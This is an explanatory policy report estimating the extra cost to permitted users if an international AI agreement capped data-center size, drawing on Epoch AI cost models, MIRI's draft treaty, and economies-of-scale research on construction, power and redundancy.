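# The cost of splitting AI computing into small data centers

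## What a dispersal rule would require, and what a year of AI computing costs

A dispersal rule limits how much artificial intelligence (AI) computing is allowed at one site. Governments could include one in an international agreement that restricts the training of new AI systems. Owners of AI chips would then have to spread them across many small data centers instead of keeping them in a few very large ones.

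Companies build very large sites partly because training a leading AI model takes many chips working together, and partly because some of a data center's costs rise more slowly than its size. A dispersal rule would reduce that cost saving for everyone, including permitted users. These are users whose computing stays legal under the agreement, such as a firm that runs existing models for its customers or a university laboratory. The dispersal penalty is the extra amount permitted users would pay each year per unit of useful computing, as a percentage of the cost at a very large site.

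Permitted computing could be a big business. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, existing AI capabilities could drive years of economic growth even if work on the most advanced models stopped, and getting the full benefit would take more data-center capacity than exists now.

### Why an agreement might cap the size of a site

A cap on site size would restrict the training of large models much more than their everyday use. Developers divide the training work among thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results every few seconds or faster. Short, fast cables carry that traffic inside one building, but links between distant buildings are slower and leave chips idle while they wait for data. A finished model usually fits on one server or one rack of servers, so many small sites can serve its users. Developers can try to train across separate locations,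 but the largest successful run of that kind has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

The cap would also delay forbidden training if a government left the agreement. A very large site could switch to a forbidden run almost at once, but chips scattered across a thousand sites would be of little use for one until engineers had moved or connected them.

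Besides a limit on megawatts, a dispersal rule would have to set a minimum distance between sites or a limit on the data links that join them. Otherwise, ten buildings side by side, connected by fast cables, would amount to one large site. Inspectors would have to check both the distances and the links. Dispersal would also add costs, because buildings in ten different towns can't share a substation, a repair crew and a guard post as they could on one campus.

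Consolidation, the opposite policy, gathers AI chips into a few monitored facilities, where inspectors can see what the chips are doing. A facility may be as large as its owner likes, because the agreement restricts how the chips are used rather than their number.

### What published proposals would do with the chips

The published proposals lean toward consolidation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft agreement released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would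 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the same computing speed as one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers would stay in place and in private hands, but inspectors would monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them over the network, as cloud computing customers already do.

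The 16-chip line fits the training limits. Running at half their peak speed, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI training, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a set this small could do modest work without supervision, but anything forbidden would take a long time. The line limits only the size of unmonitored sets, so a company could keep 100,000 chips in one building if it allowed inspections.

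In *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and the world delays building it until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, describes the rules for chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Other countries that accept the rules receive benefits that include data centers on their own territory, which would spread sites among countries. Alexander mentions no limit on the size of a site, and moving chips into licensed facilities is closer to consolidation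 than to dispersal.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a dispersal rule would cost. The closest is a guess in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent". That guess covers registration and inspection, but not the additional buildings, power equipment and staff that small sites would need, so an estimate of the added cost has to start from what ordinary data centers cost to build and run.

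### Site sizes from 20 kilowatts to a gigawatt

Engineers usually describe the size of a data center by its electrical power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides that power into nested layers. The innermost layer is the AI chips. The next is the servers, which also hold ordinary processors and storage, followed by all the information technology (IT) equipment, including the switches that connect the servers. The outermost layer is the whole facility, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Site size here means the power a site can supply to all its IT equipment, which engineers call the IT load.

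The table below covers six site sizes, from MIRI's exemption to the largest sites now opening. The smallest, 20 kilowatts, is roughly what 16 H100s need. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum draw of a DGX H200, an Nvidia server with eight H200 chips, close successors to the H100. Two of these servers would therefore use about all of the site's power. The chip counts assume 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is 20 kilowatts divided by 16. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a site full of them would hold more H100-equivalents than the table shows. The last column applies a single rate of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the cost at a 1-gigawatt site before any dispersal penalty.

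| Site size (IT load) | H100s it can power | Sites needed to hold 1 gigawatt | Yearly cost per site at the 1-gigawatt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatts | 16 | 50,000 | $170,000 |
| 1 megawatt | 800 | 1,000 | $8.5 million |
| 5 megawatts | 4,000 | 200 | $42.5 million |
| 20 megawatts | 16,000 | 50 | $170 million |
| 100 megawatts | 80,000 | 10 | $850 million |
| 1 gigawatt | 800,000 | 1 | $8.5 billion |

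Caps at these sizes would restrain training to very different degrees. If 16 H100s need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP, the 800 chips of a 1-megawatt site need about two weeks, and a gigawatt of H100s needs about 20 minutes if its owner can keep them all equally busy. To prevent such a run with a cap alone, governments would have to set it among the smallest sizes in the table. If they also monitored each site, they could set a looser cap.

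A gigawatt is a realistic baseline because companies are now building at that size. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more would come online during 2026, each run by a different hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud and AI companies, and hyperscale sites are those of 100 megawatts or more that they run or commission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of the largest sites, whose 13 American data centers then held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of all those delivered worldwide. The average is about 190,000 per site, more than twice what 100 megawatts of H100s provide, so even the loosest cap in the table would probably break up most of the computing in that group. Some of the other 85% may already be in sites small enough to escape a cap.

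### What a megawatt costs for a year

Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1-gigawatt AI data center owned and operated by an American hyperscaler costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt of IT load. Epoch used American averages for many prices and assumed that all power comes from the grid.

A yearly figure requires a way to treat things that a company buys once and uses for years. The modellers multiply each up-front cost by a capital recovery factor, which is the share of that cost to charge to each year. It works like the payment on a mortgage: equal yearly payments at that rate repay the price and also cover the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect. For an asset that lasts *n* years and a cost of capital *r*, the factor is

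*r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

At an illustrative 10% cost of capital, the factor is about 0.13 for an asset that lasts 15 years and 0.23 for one that lasts six. Epoch AI uses 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers and network equipment. A million dollars of buildings therefore costs $130,000 a year, and a million dollars of servers costs $240,000. Land does not wear out, so its annual cost in the model is only the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

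The central quantity for electricity is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and electrical losses used no power. The model uses 1.14, a figure for AI data centers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, though PUE varies with the size of a site. It also assumes a utilization rate of 71%, the average share of available power that the equipment draws. One megawatt of IT capacity therefore draws 0.71 megawatts on average, and the whole site draws 0.81 megawatts per megawatt of capacity. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to about 7,090 megawatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices in the states where developers build data centers, the bill is $0.59 million, or 7% of the total.

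The other lines rest on a mixture of industry sources:

- Servers: the model fills the site with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 chips. The power that one rack needs determines how many fit, and the prices come from the research firm SemiAnalysis.
- Network: this line covers whatever a cluster of chips costs beyond its servers.
- Building: the figure is an average of construction costs in the main American markets, with 7–10% on top for liquid cooling. Separate estimates cover the electrical substation and the fiber-optic cable that links the site to the outside.
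- Labor: the modellers multiply a consultancy's estimate of staff numbers by typical wages.
- Land: 18 large data centers supply the ratio of acres to megawatts.
- Tax: sales tax is zero, because most states exempt data center equipment, and property tax is net of the reductions that states and towns grant to large projects. Many of those deals are only partly public, which makes the tax line uncertain.

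The remaining costs are maintenance and water. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the servers' share of the yearly total at 60%, the up-front investment at $38 billion and the yearly operating costs at $0.9 billion. We can work out the other main shares from these figures. Per megawatt, operating costs of $0.9 million leave $7.6 million a year for capital. If the building factor of 0.13 applied to the whole $38 million investment, the yearly charge would be only $4.9 million. The other $2.7 million must come from equipment with the higher factor of 0.24, which implies that the investment consists of about $24 million of servers and network and about $14 million of building, substation and fiber.

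| Cost line | Yearly cost per megawatt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 million | 60% |
| Network | about $0.7 million | about 8% |
| Building, substation and fiber | about $1.8 million | about 21% |
| Energy | $0.59 million | 7% |
| Labor, maintenance, land, tax and water together | about $0.3 million | about 4% |

The split between network and building is the weakest part of this reconstruction. The published inputs are rounded, and the rounding alone could shift up to half a million dollars between the two. Other estimates suggest that the split is about right. Epoch AI's data center hub puts everything except IT hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate for a 1-gigawatt site in Texas, in which chips and servers account for $17.1 billion of $30 billion, leaving about $13 billion for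 the rest. For the network, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a summary of work by the investment research firm Bernstein, puts switches at about 3% of up-front spending, and copper cables and two kinds of network card at 2–3% each, for a total of 9–12%. The reconstruction implies slightly less, about 8%.

### Why chips limit the effect of a costlier building

Servers and network equipment account for more than two-thirds of the yearly cost. A chip of a given type costs about the same wherever its owner installs it, apart from discounts for large orders, so splitting a site mostly affects the other costs, such as the building and electricity. If a small site's building cost 50% more per megawatt, the yearly total would rise by $0.9 million, or about 11%. If the building cost twice as much, the total would rise by 21%. A 50% higher electricity price would add between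 3% and 4%.

Lost work matters more, because the entire bill is then spread over less computing. If the chips in a small site did 10% less useful work in a year, each unit of work would cost 11% more, about the same as the effect of the 50% increase in building costs. Any savings from a cheaper small building could therefore be lost if its chips were idle more often.

Fixed costs per site make up a larger share of the budget at smaller sites. Suppose each site needs $85,000 a year for fixed expenses, such as part of a technician's time and an alarm contract. That adds a negligible amount to the yearly cost of a gigawatt site and 1% to that of a 1-megawatt site. It adds 50% at 20 kilowatts, where the whole yearly bill at the baseline rate is about $170,000. Expenses that together make up only 4% of the cost of a gigawatt site could therefore become a large part of the cost of a very small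 one.

The chips' share of the yearly cost also depends on how long they last. The gigawatt site would have cost about $13 billion a year if Epoch AI had assumed that IT equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if it had assumed seven. The same increase in building costs would raise the lower total by a larger percentage.

### The earlier 100-megawatt model

An earlier version of this model, by Amelia Michael, put the cost of a 100-megawatt site at $10.8 million per megawatt, 27% more than the $8.5 million in the 1-gigawatt version. The earlier site used DGX H100 servers, with eight chips each, while the later one uses GB200 racks, which have a different price and power draw. Epoch AI also replaced some of the prices with newer ones. Without a version that changes only the size, nobody can tell how much of the $2.3 million difference is a saving from scale. The penalty at 100 megawatts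 could be more than 27%, since newer prices could have raised costs in the later version and hidden part of the saving.

Costs per megawatt can also mislead when the chips differ. A megawatt of GB200 racks does far more computing than a megawatt of H100 servers, so the cost per unit of computing fell by more than the cost per megawatt. That additional fall came from the better chip and would have happened at a site of any size, so a fair comparison of small and large sites has to use the same chips in both.

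## Savings that come from a large site and savings that come from a large owner

A company that splits a gigawatt site into 50 sites of 20 megawatts loses only its site-level economies of scale, the savings that grow with the size of a single site. For example, one big chiller costs less per megawatt than several small ones. Firm-level economies of scale, such as a discount on an order for 100,000 chips, grow with how much the company buys or runs in total. The company keeps these because it still owns the same chips and is still one of the chipmakers' biggest customers.

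Economists who study manufacturing have long made this distinction. The economist Joe S. Bain's encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* separates the plant, which stands on a single site, from the firm, which may manage several plants. Larger plants save money because some machines and specialists come only in whole units, so a small plant may have to pay for a press or an engineer it can't keep fully busy. Larger firms save through shared management, shorter shipping routes, and the lower prices and cheaper loans that big customers can demand. Bain calls the last two savings "strictly pecuniary" because the buyer pays less but production uses as many resources as before. A permitted user who lost a chip discount would pay more, but most of the extra money would go to the chip's seller.

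### The Walmart argument

Church, Greenberg and Hamilton, all of Microsoft, made the same distinction for data centers in *On Delivering Embarrassingly Distributed Cloud Services* (2008). They wrote about services such as email, whose servers have little need to communicate with one another. They accepted that big cloud companies pay less for many things, including long-distance data links, but argued that this is not a reason to build big data centers. Walmart gets good terms from its suppliers because it sells so much in total, and it would get the same terms if it sold the same goods through more, smaller stores. By this reasoning, a company that buys a million processor cores gets the same price whether it installs them in one place or in a thousand.

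The argument is strongest for equipment that an owner orders centrally and can install anywhere, which accounts for most of an AI budget. It is weaker for whatever the owner has to build or staff locally. Church and colleagues grant that large sites may have advantages in taxes, location and bringing staff together, and that supplying and auditing very many sites could become overwhelming.

Walmart's history also shows that savings depend on how close together a company's sites are, as well as on its total sales. The economist Thomas Holmes (2008), in *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, studied the order in which Walmart opened its stores. The company spread outward from Arkansas and nearly always built close to stores it already had, even though neighboring stores took customers from each other. Holmes inferred from the sales Walmart gave up that a dense network saves it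 a substantial amount, probably much more than it saves on trucking alone. A dispersal rule that set a minimum distance between sites would take away density as well as size, so one repair crew or stock of spare parts could serve fewer chips within an hour's drive.

Electricity is a clearer exception. Virginia lets any customer with a demand above 5 megawatts choose its own power supplier. In 2017 Walmart asked the state's regulator for permission to combine the demand of 164 stores to pass that threshold. The regulator refused, partly because the change could shift up to $69 million of costs to other customers over ten years. The state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Wal-Mart Stores East, LP v. State Corporation Commission* (2020), so Walmart could not use its total size to qualify.

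The regulator can allow an owner to combine sites, as it did for the Reynolds Group's six sites in 2018, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia State Corporation Commission Approves First Retail Customer Request for Load Aggregation* (2018). Still, a 20-megawatt data center in Virginia has the right to choose its electricity supplier, while an owner of 1-megawatt sites would need the regulator's permission. Church and colleagues did not extend the Walmart argument to power either. In their comparison of a data center with 1,125 condominiums full of servers, electricity costs three times as much per kilowatt-hour in the condominiums.

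### The smallest efficient site

How much an owner loses by splitting a site depends on the size at which the savings from building larger stop. According to Bain, the cost per unit falls as a plant grows, until the plant reaches the minimum optimal scale. A plant larger than that is no cheaper per unit, because it is in effect several efficient plants side by side. A cap on site size above that scale would cost the owner almost nothing, while the added cost of a lower cap would depend on how steeply unit costs rise as sites shrink.

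In many industries, unit costs rise slowly at first as plants get smaller. Bain studied 20 American manufacturing industries in the early 1950s, and plants at a quarter to a half of the minimum efficient size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of them. He also looked for further savings in firms that ran several efficient plants. Of the 12 industries with usable data, half showed none, and the other half showed savings of 2–4%. His plant comparison covered only modest cuts in size, whereas a 20-kilowatt site is one fifty-thousandth the size of a gigawatt site.

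For data centers, the best evidence comes from James Hamilton, one of the three who made the Walmart argument, who later moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In *How Many Data Centers Needed World-Wide* (2017), he wrote that AWS could easily build 100-megawatt facilities but chose to build at about 32 megawatts, because the savings from a larger facility grow only logarithmically while the damage from losing it grows in proportion to its size. He called the gain from going to 100 megawatts slight. Data Center Dynamics reported similar figures from a talk in which he put the best size at 25–32 megawatts and said costs improved much more slowly at 60–120 megawatts.

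If the savings are exactly logarithmic, every doubling in size saves the same amount. A 32-megawatt site is about five doublings below a gigawatt and five above 1 megawatt, so shrinking from a gigawatt to 32 megawatts would raise costs about as much as shrinking from 32 megawatts to 1 megawatt. Hamilton did not say how much each doubling saves, and fixed costs per site probably make the savings per doubling larger among small sites. His 32-megawatt figure is also a compromise between cost and outage risk, so it is only a rough guide to the minimum efficient size.

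AI companies now build far larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The minimum efficient size may not have risen as fast, because companies also gather chips in one place to train large models. A permitted user who only runs finished models has little need to do that.

A site may not have a single minimum efficient size. *Costs and Size of Plants*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that each operation within a firm can have its own lowest-cost size. In a data center, a guard post might reach its lowest cost per megawatt at a different size than a substation or a cooling plant does.

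### Microsoft's 80% estimate

The best-known estimate of economies of scale in data centers is much larger than Hamilton's remarks suggest. In *The Economics of the Cloud*, Harms and Yamartino (2010), who both worked in Microsoft's strategy group, modeled the total cost of owning and running data centers of different sizes. They found that a job that uses 10% of a traditional server costs 80% less in a facility with 100,000 servers than in one with 1,000. The job therefore costs five times as much in the small facility, which would be a dispersal penalty of 400%.

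Both facilities are small by current standards. At the 250 watts per server that Church and colleagues use, 1,000 servers need 0.25 megawatts and 100,000 need 25 megawatts. The estimate therefore covers facilities only up to about the size that AWS later chose, and it doesn't show what an owner would lose by going from a gigawatt to 25 megawatts.

A bigger problem is that the model changes the size of the owner along with the size of the site. Harms and Yamartino's small cloud has fewer customers and less buying power than their large one, as well as a smaller building. If a dispersal rule split the large cloud into 100 facilities with 1,000 servers each, its owner would still have 100,000 servers and all its customers. The table sorts the sources of saving in their model by whether that owner would keep them after the split.

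| Source of saving | Harms and Yamartino's evidence | What the saving depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Less power lost to cooling and conversion | PUE tends to be significantly lower in large facilities | Site |
| Cheaper electricity | As little as 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in some places, against a US commercial average of 10.15 | Location, and the size of the site or the owner, depending on the utility |
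| Fewer administrators | One per 140 servers in a traditional company, one per several thousand in a cloud data center | Mostly owner |
| Security and reliability | The necessary investment is largely fixed | Site for guards and fences, owner for expertise and software |
| Cheaper hardware | Discounts of up to 30% | Owner |
| Pooled demand | Users with different busy hours share servers | Owner, if work can move between sites |
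| Shared applications | Staff update one copy for many customers | Owner |

The labor figures reflect a difference in methods as much as in size. A traditional company's administrators do by hand much of what a cloud company automates. The automation works over a network, so a cloud company could keep most of the saving even if its servers were spread across many sites. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan, 2010) gives nearly the same ratios, about 140 servers per administrator in a medium-sized data center and more than 1,000 in a very large one. But both papers cite Hamilton for the figure of 140, so their agreement adds little evidence.

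Hardware discounts matter most for AI. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt-year costs $8.5 million, of which servers and network equipment make up about $5.8 million. An owner who lost a 30% discount on that equipment would pay 43% more for it, which would add $2.5 million, or 29%, to the total cost. Doubling the cost of the building would add less. A company that kept ownership of its chips and only spread them across smaller sites would keep the whole discount. Electricity made up 15–20% of the total cost in 2010 but makes up 7% in Epoch AI's model, so site-level savings on power now matter less.

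Much of the 80% saving probably comes from sharing servers among customers rather than from buildings or prices. A job that uses a tenth of a server leaves the rest idle unless other jobs share it, so the example that Harms and Yamartino chose gives a large saving to anyone who can pool many customers. In their results, a private cloud, which serves one organization, costs about ten times as much per unit of service as a public cloud if it has about 1,000 servers. If that public cloud has 100,000 servers, a public cloud with only 1,000 would cost five times as much as the large one. The private cloud would then cost twice as much as a public cloud of the same size because it serves only one organization.

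Harms and Yamartino's blog post *Economics of the Cloud* says only that large clouds "could one day" cost "up to" 80% less, from cheaper supply, pooled demand and shared applications combined. For an owner who keeps its chips, only the site-level part of cheaper supply counts toward the dispersal penalty, and the combined figure doesn't show how large that part is.

The comparison is cleaner when one company changes its number of sites, because the owner stays the same. Intel went from more than 100 data centers to 75 in 2008 and saved $95 million that year, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Better pooling probably explains little of the saving, since 85% of Intel's servers did engineering work and were already 90% busy. The saving can't be expressed as a percentage without Intel's total computing bill.

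### How the form of the rule changes the loss

A basic dispersal rule caps the size of a site but not the number of sites one owner may have. Governments could also cap each owner's total holdings, perhaps because they feared that a company with a thousand sites could bring its chips together if the agreement collapsed. Or they could forbid shared operation, so that no site could pass work to another or take instructions from a common control room.

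| Saving | Site cap only | Site cap and owner cap | Site cap and ban on shared operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger equipment, lower PUE, shared guards | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Hardware discounts | Kept | Lost, unless owners buy jointly | Kept |
| Central administration | Kept | Partly lost | Lost |
| Security expertise and management software | Kept | Partly lost | Mostly kept |
| Backup between sites | Kept | Partly lost | Lost |
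| Pooled demand | Kept | Partly lost | Lost |

If a cap limits only the size of each site, the owner loses the savings in the first row and perhaps a favorable electricity rate. Whether it keeps the other savings depends on how well it manages many sites.

An owner cap would put the hardware discount at risk. A company limited to 1 megawatt would buy about $24 million of servers and network equipment, a thousandth of the order for a gigawatt site. The 29% increase is an upper limit, since Harms and Yamartino's "up to 30 percent" described ordinary servers in 2010, and AI chips may sell on different terms. If large buyers now get 10% off, the increase would be about 8%. Small owners could recover part of the loss by ordering through a buying group and hiring outside firms for security and administration. Bain found that having several plants saves a manufacturer at most 4%, which suggests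 a small loss, but he also found significant firm-level savings in food distribution, a business much closer to Walmart's.

A ban on shared operation would not affect the discount, but it would make each site less useful. Hamilton explained in a comment below *How Many Data Centers Needed World-Wide* that when sites back one another up, an owner with three sites needs a third of its capacity in reserve to cover the loss of one, and an owner with four needs a quarter. A site that must run alone needs its own generators and spare equipment, or its users have to accept more outages.

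Isolated sites also need more spare capacity for sudden peaks in demand. In a formula from Church and colleagues, *m* is the average load in busy hours, *a* measures how bursty it is, and *n* is the safety margin the owner wants. One pooled site needs a capacity of *m* + *n*√(*am*), while *K* sites that can't share work need *m* + *n*√(*Kam*) between them. A hundred isolated sites need ten times as much spare capacity as one pooled site, if their peaks are independent.

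Church and colleagues note that with a fixed number of sites, this spare capacity shrinks toward zero as a share of the total when demand grows. Under a cap on site size, an owner whose demand doubled would need twice as many sites, and the spare capacity would stay at *n*√(*a*/*s*) of the load, where *s* is the average load of one site. Cutting the cap to a hundredth of its size would make that share ten times larger.

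## Construction cost per megawatt

An owner who splits a large site keeps the same chips and discounts but needs more buildings. Small buildings tend to cost more per megawatt because some items cost the same at any size, big machines are usually cheaper per kilowatt than small ones, and a small site needs more spare equipment relative to its load. How much more they cost is uncertain, partly because the biggest campuses consist largely of ordinary buildings built side by side.

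### Costs that every site has to pay

Besides its power and cooling equipment, a data center site often needs new power lines and a new fiber-optic line to the nearest internet junction, according to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry. It also needs fences, cameras, fire detectors and a fire suppression system. The cost of digging a fiber trench depends on where the site is, and hardly at all on how many chips it holds.

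Suppose, for illustration, that these items, together with permits and design work, cost $1 million per site. At a 20-megawatt site, that adds $50,000 per megawatt, less than half a percent of a typical construction cost of $12 million per megawatt. At a 1-megawatt site, it adds 8%. At 20 kilowatts, the load of two servers, it would add $50 million per megawatt, so the owner would use an existing room rather than put up a building.

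Other costs grow with the size of the site, but more slowly. For example, 100 equal square plots in separate places need ten times as much fence as one square plot with the same total area.

Each site also needs its own land purchase or lease. Pete Jones of Yondr, a data center developer, said in Data Center Dynamics' *Finding the right scale for data center deployments* (2021) that hyperscalers did not want to spread their computing over many small sites, because they could not handle the paperwork for 800 leases. Splitting a gigawatt into 1-megawatt sites would require 1,000 leases.

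Design is different because an owner can reuse the same drawings. In *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*, McKinsey advises developers to standardize 60–80% of a design and adapt the rest to the site. An owner of 50 identical sites would pay for the standard part once, so that part is a firm-level cost.

### How equipment cost changes with size

Engineers often estimate the cost of equipment with the rule

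C = k × size^a,

where *C* is the cost, *k* is a constant for the type of equipment, and the exponent *a* measures how fast cost rises with size. If *a* is 1, twice the capacity costs twice as much. If *a* is below 1, the cost per megawatt falls as the equipment gets bigger. An exponent of about 0.6 is a traditional rule of thumb for tanks and similar equipment, because a bigger tank needs less wall for each liter it holds.

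If a 100-megawatt facility costs $1.2 billion, or $12 million per megawatt, the rule gives an estimate of the cost of a 10-megawatt facility.

| Exponent | Cost of a 10-megawatt facility | Cost per megawatt | Increase per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $301 million | $30 million | 151% |
| 0.9 | $151 million | $15 million | 26% |

The gap between the two exponents' estimates widens over a larger range. Going from a gigawatt down to 1 megawatt, an exponent of 0.9 doubles the cost per megawatt, while an exponent of 0.6 multiplies it by 16, to about $190 million. Real 1-megawatt data centers cost far less than that, so an exponent of 0.6 can't describe whole data centers over such a range, though it may suit a single machine.

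The reason is that builders of large sites mostly buy more machines instead of bigger ones. In Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*, electrical equipment and its installation make up 48% of the cost of a liquid-cooled American data center, and mechanical equipment, mainly for cooling, another 33%. The building's structure and interior account for 9%, and the contractor's overheads and fees for 10%. Much of the equipment comes in standard sizes. According to McKinsey, the diesel generators at large sites usually supply 3.5–4 megawatts each, so a data center of 30–60 megawatts needs eight to 15 of them, not counting spares, and a one-gigawatt site needs up to 290. Apart from any bulk discount, ten times as many generators cost ten times as much. The exponent for such equipment should therefore be close to 1, except at sites too small to need one full standard machine,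 where the cost per megawatt can rise steeply as the site shrinks.

### The cost of spare units

Most data centers keep spare equipment so they can keep running when something breaks. Under N+1 redundancy, a site that needs *N* generators or chillers to carry its full load installs *N* + 1, so any one can fail. Each unit carries 1/*N* of the load, so the spare adds 1/*N* to the capacity the owner has to buy. That is an extra 100% for a site that needs one unit, 50% for two, 25% for four and 10% for ten.

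The table applies this to generators of up to 4 megawatts. It counts only the IT load and leaves out the power for cooling.

| Site size | Generators needed | Generators with one spare | Excess capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 megawatts | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 20 megawatts | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 100 megawatts | 25 | 26 | 4% |

An owner can reduce excess capacity by using smaller generators. A 1-megawatt site could install five 250-kilowatt generators instead of two 1-megawatt ones, which cuts the excess from 100% to 25%. Smaller generators usually cost more per kilowatt, however, which limits the savings.

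The cost rule gives that limit. For a site with load *L*, the total cost of *N* + 1 units is *k*(*N* + 1)(*L*/*N*)^*a*, which is lowest when *N* = *a*/(1 − *a*). With an exponent of 0.9, the cheapest choice is nine working units and one spare. Each unit costs about 25% more per kilowatt than one big unit, and the spare adds 11% to the capacity, so the set costs 38% more than a single big unit with no spare. Two big units would cost 100% more. With an exponent of 0.6, small units are so expensive that three half-size ones cost almost as much as two full-size ones. Using smaller units with one spare therefore works well only for equipment whose price is nearly proportional to its capacity.

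Spares affect only part of the construction cost. A 50-megawatt building needs about 13 generators plus one spare. Having one spare for every four generators instead raises the installed capacity by 16%. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* puts power infrastructure at 21% of the cost of a new site. If only that part rose by 16%, the total would rise by about 3%. If everything electrical and mechanical did, which is 81% of the cost in Turner & Townsend's breakdown, the total would rise by 13%. The 13% is an upper limit, since cables and pipes don't need to grow by 16% when the number of generators changes.

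### Current prices and the effect of location

Building a data center on undeveloped land in the United States or Canada costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips, according to CRE Daily's report on the 2026 construction cost guide from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield. The average has risen 21% since late 2024, compared with general inflation of about 5%. The range includes land, at 7% of the total, and a 16% allowance for unexpected costs.

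The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, but the difference may have nothing to do with size. Texas is among the cheapest places to build, and Silicon Valley, Chicago and New York are among the most expensive. In Turner & Townsend's index, conventional air-cooled data centers cost $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte, North Carolina, $9.8 million in Phoenix, $13.3 million in Silicon Valley and $15.2 million in Tokyo. Building in Silicon Valley therefore costs 40% more than building in Charlotte.

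The quality of the building matters about as much. TechNode Global, reporting on Cushman & Wakefield's guide for Asia and the Pacific, gives a range of $5.6 million to $8.6 million per megawatt for mainland China. The ratio is about 1.5, and it is almost the same in Taiwan and Vietnam. If the same ratio held in North America, location and building quality together would make the most expensive sites cost about 2.1 times as much as the cheapest, which would account for most of the 2.6-fold difference. Gleeds' *Global market report data centres* (2025) gives a range of $11.6 million to $14.65 million per megawatt within London alone, a difference of 26%.

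Building in Charlotte instead of Silicon Valley could save an owner more than a 20% premium for small size would add. A large site in Charlotte would get the same saving, so it isn't a benefit of dispersal. A dispersal rule could raise costs if its minimum distances forced some sites into expensive places. Sites in crowded cities, for example, often need several floors, which adds 20% to construction costs in the Americas, according to the real estate firm JLL.

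### Prices by site size

Few published figures break down construction cost by data center size. Rogers (2026), in *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics*, gives American construction costs for three size bands and credits them to Cushman & Wakefield's 2025 guide. Rogers works for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data center reliability. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) lists the average rent for data center space by the amount of power a customer leases, which can serve as a cross-check.

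| Size | Construction cost per megawatt (Rogers) | Compared with over 20 MW | Monthly rent per kilowatt (JLL) | Compared with over 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 kW–1 MW | not given | not given | $194 | +50% |
| 1–5 MW | $13.0 million | +26% | $157 | +22% |
| 5–20 MW | $11.7 million | +14% | $144 | +12% |
| Over 20 MW | $10.3 million | 0 | $129 | 0 |

These figures imply an exponent much closer to 0.9 than to 0.6. If a typical site is about 2.2 megawatts in the 1–5 band and 45 megawatts in the top band, Rogers's numbers fit an exponent of 0.92 and JLL's rents fit 0.93. Rents in the table's two smallest bands fit a lower exponent of about 0.86, so the cost per megawatt may rise faster as sites shrink below a megawatt or two.

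JLL also gives a rent of $327 for leases under 250 kilowatts, but this all-in price presumably includes electricity, which costs about $49 per kilowatt per month in Epoch AI's model. Subtracting that leaves roughly $278, a little more than twice the rent for the largest leases.

The two sets of numbers support each other less than they appear to. Rogers's middle figure, $11.7 million, is also the average for all American markets in Cushman & Wakefield's 2025 guide, so it may not be a separate measurement of 5–20 megawatt sites. JLL's bands describe leases, and a customer who rents 500 kilowatts often shares a large building with others. The higher rent for small leases may reflect the landlord's cost of dealing with many small customers, or those customers' weaker bargaining position.

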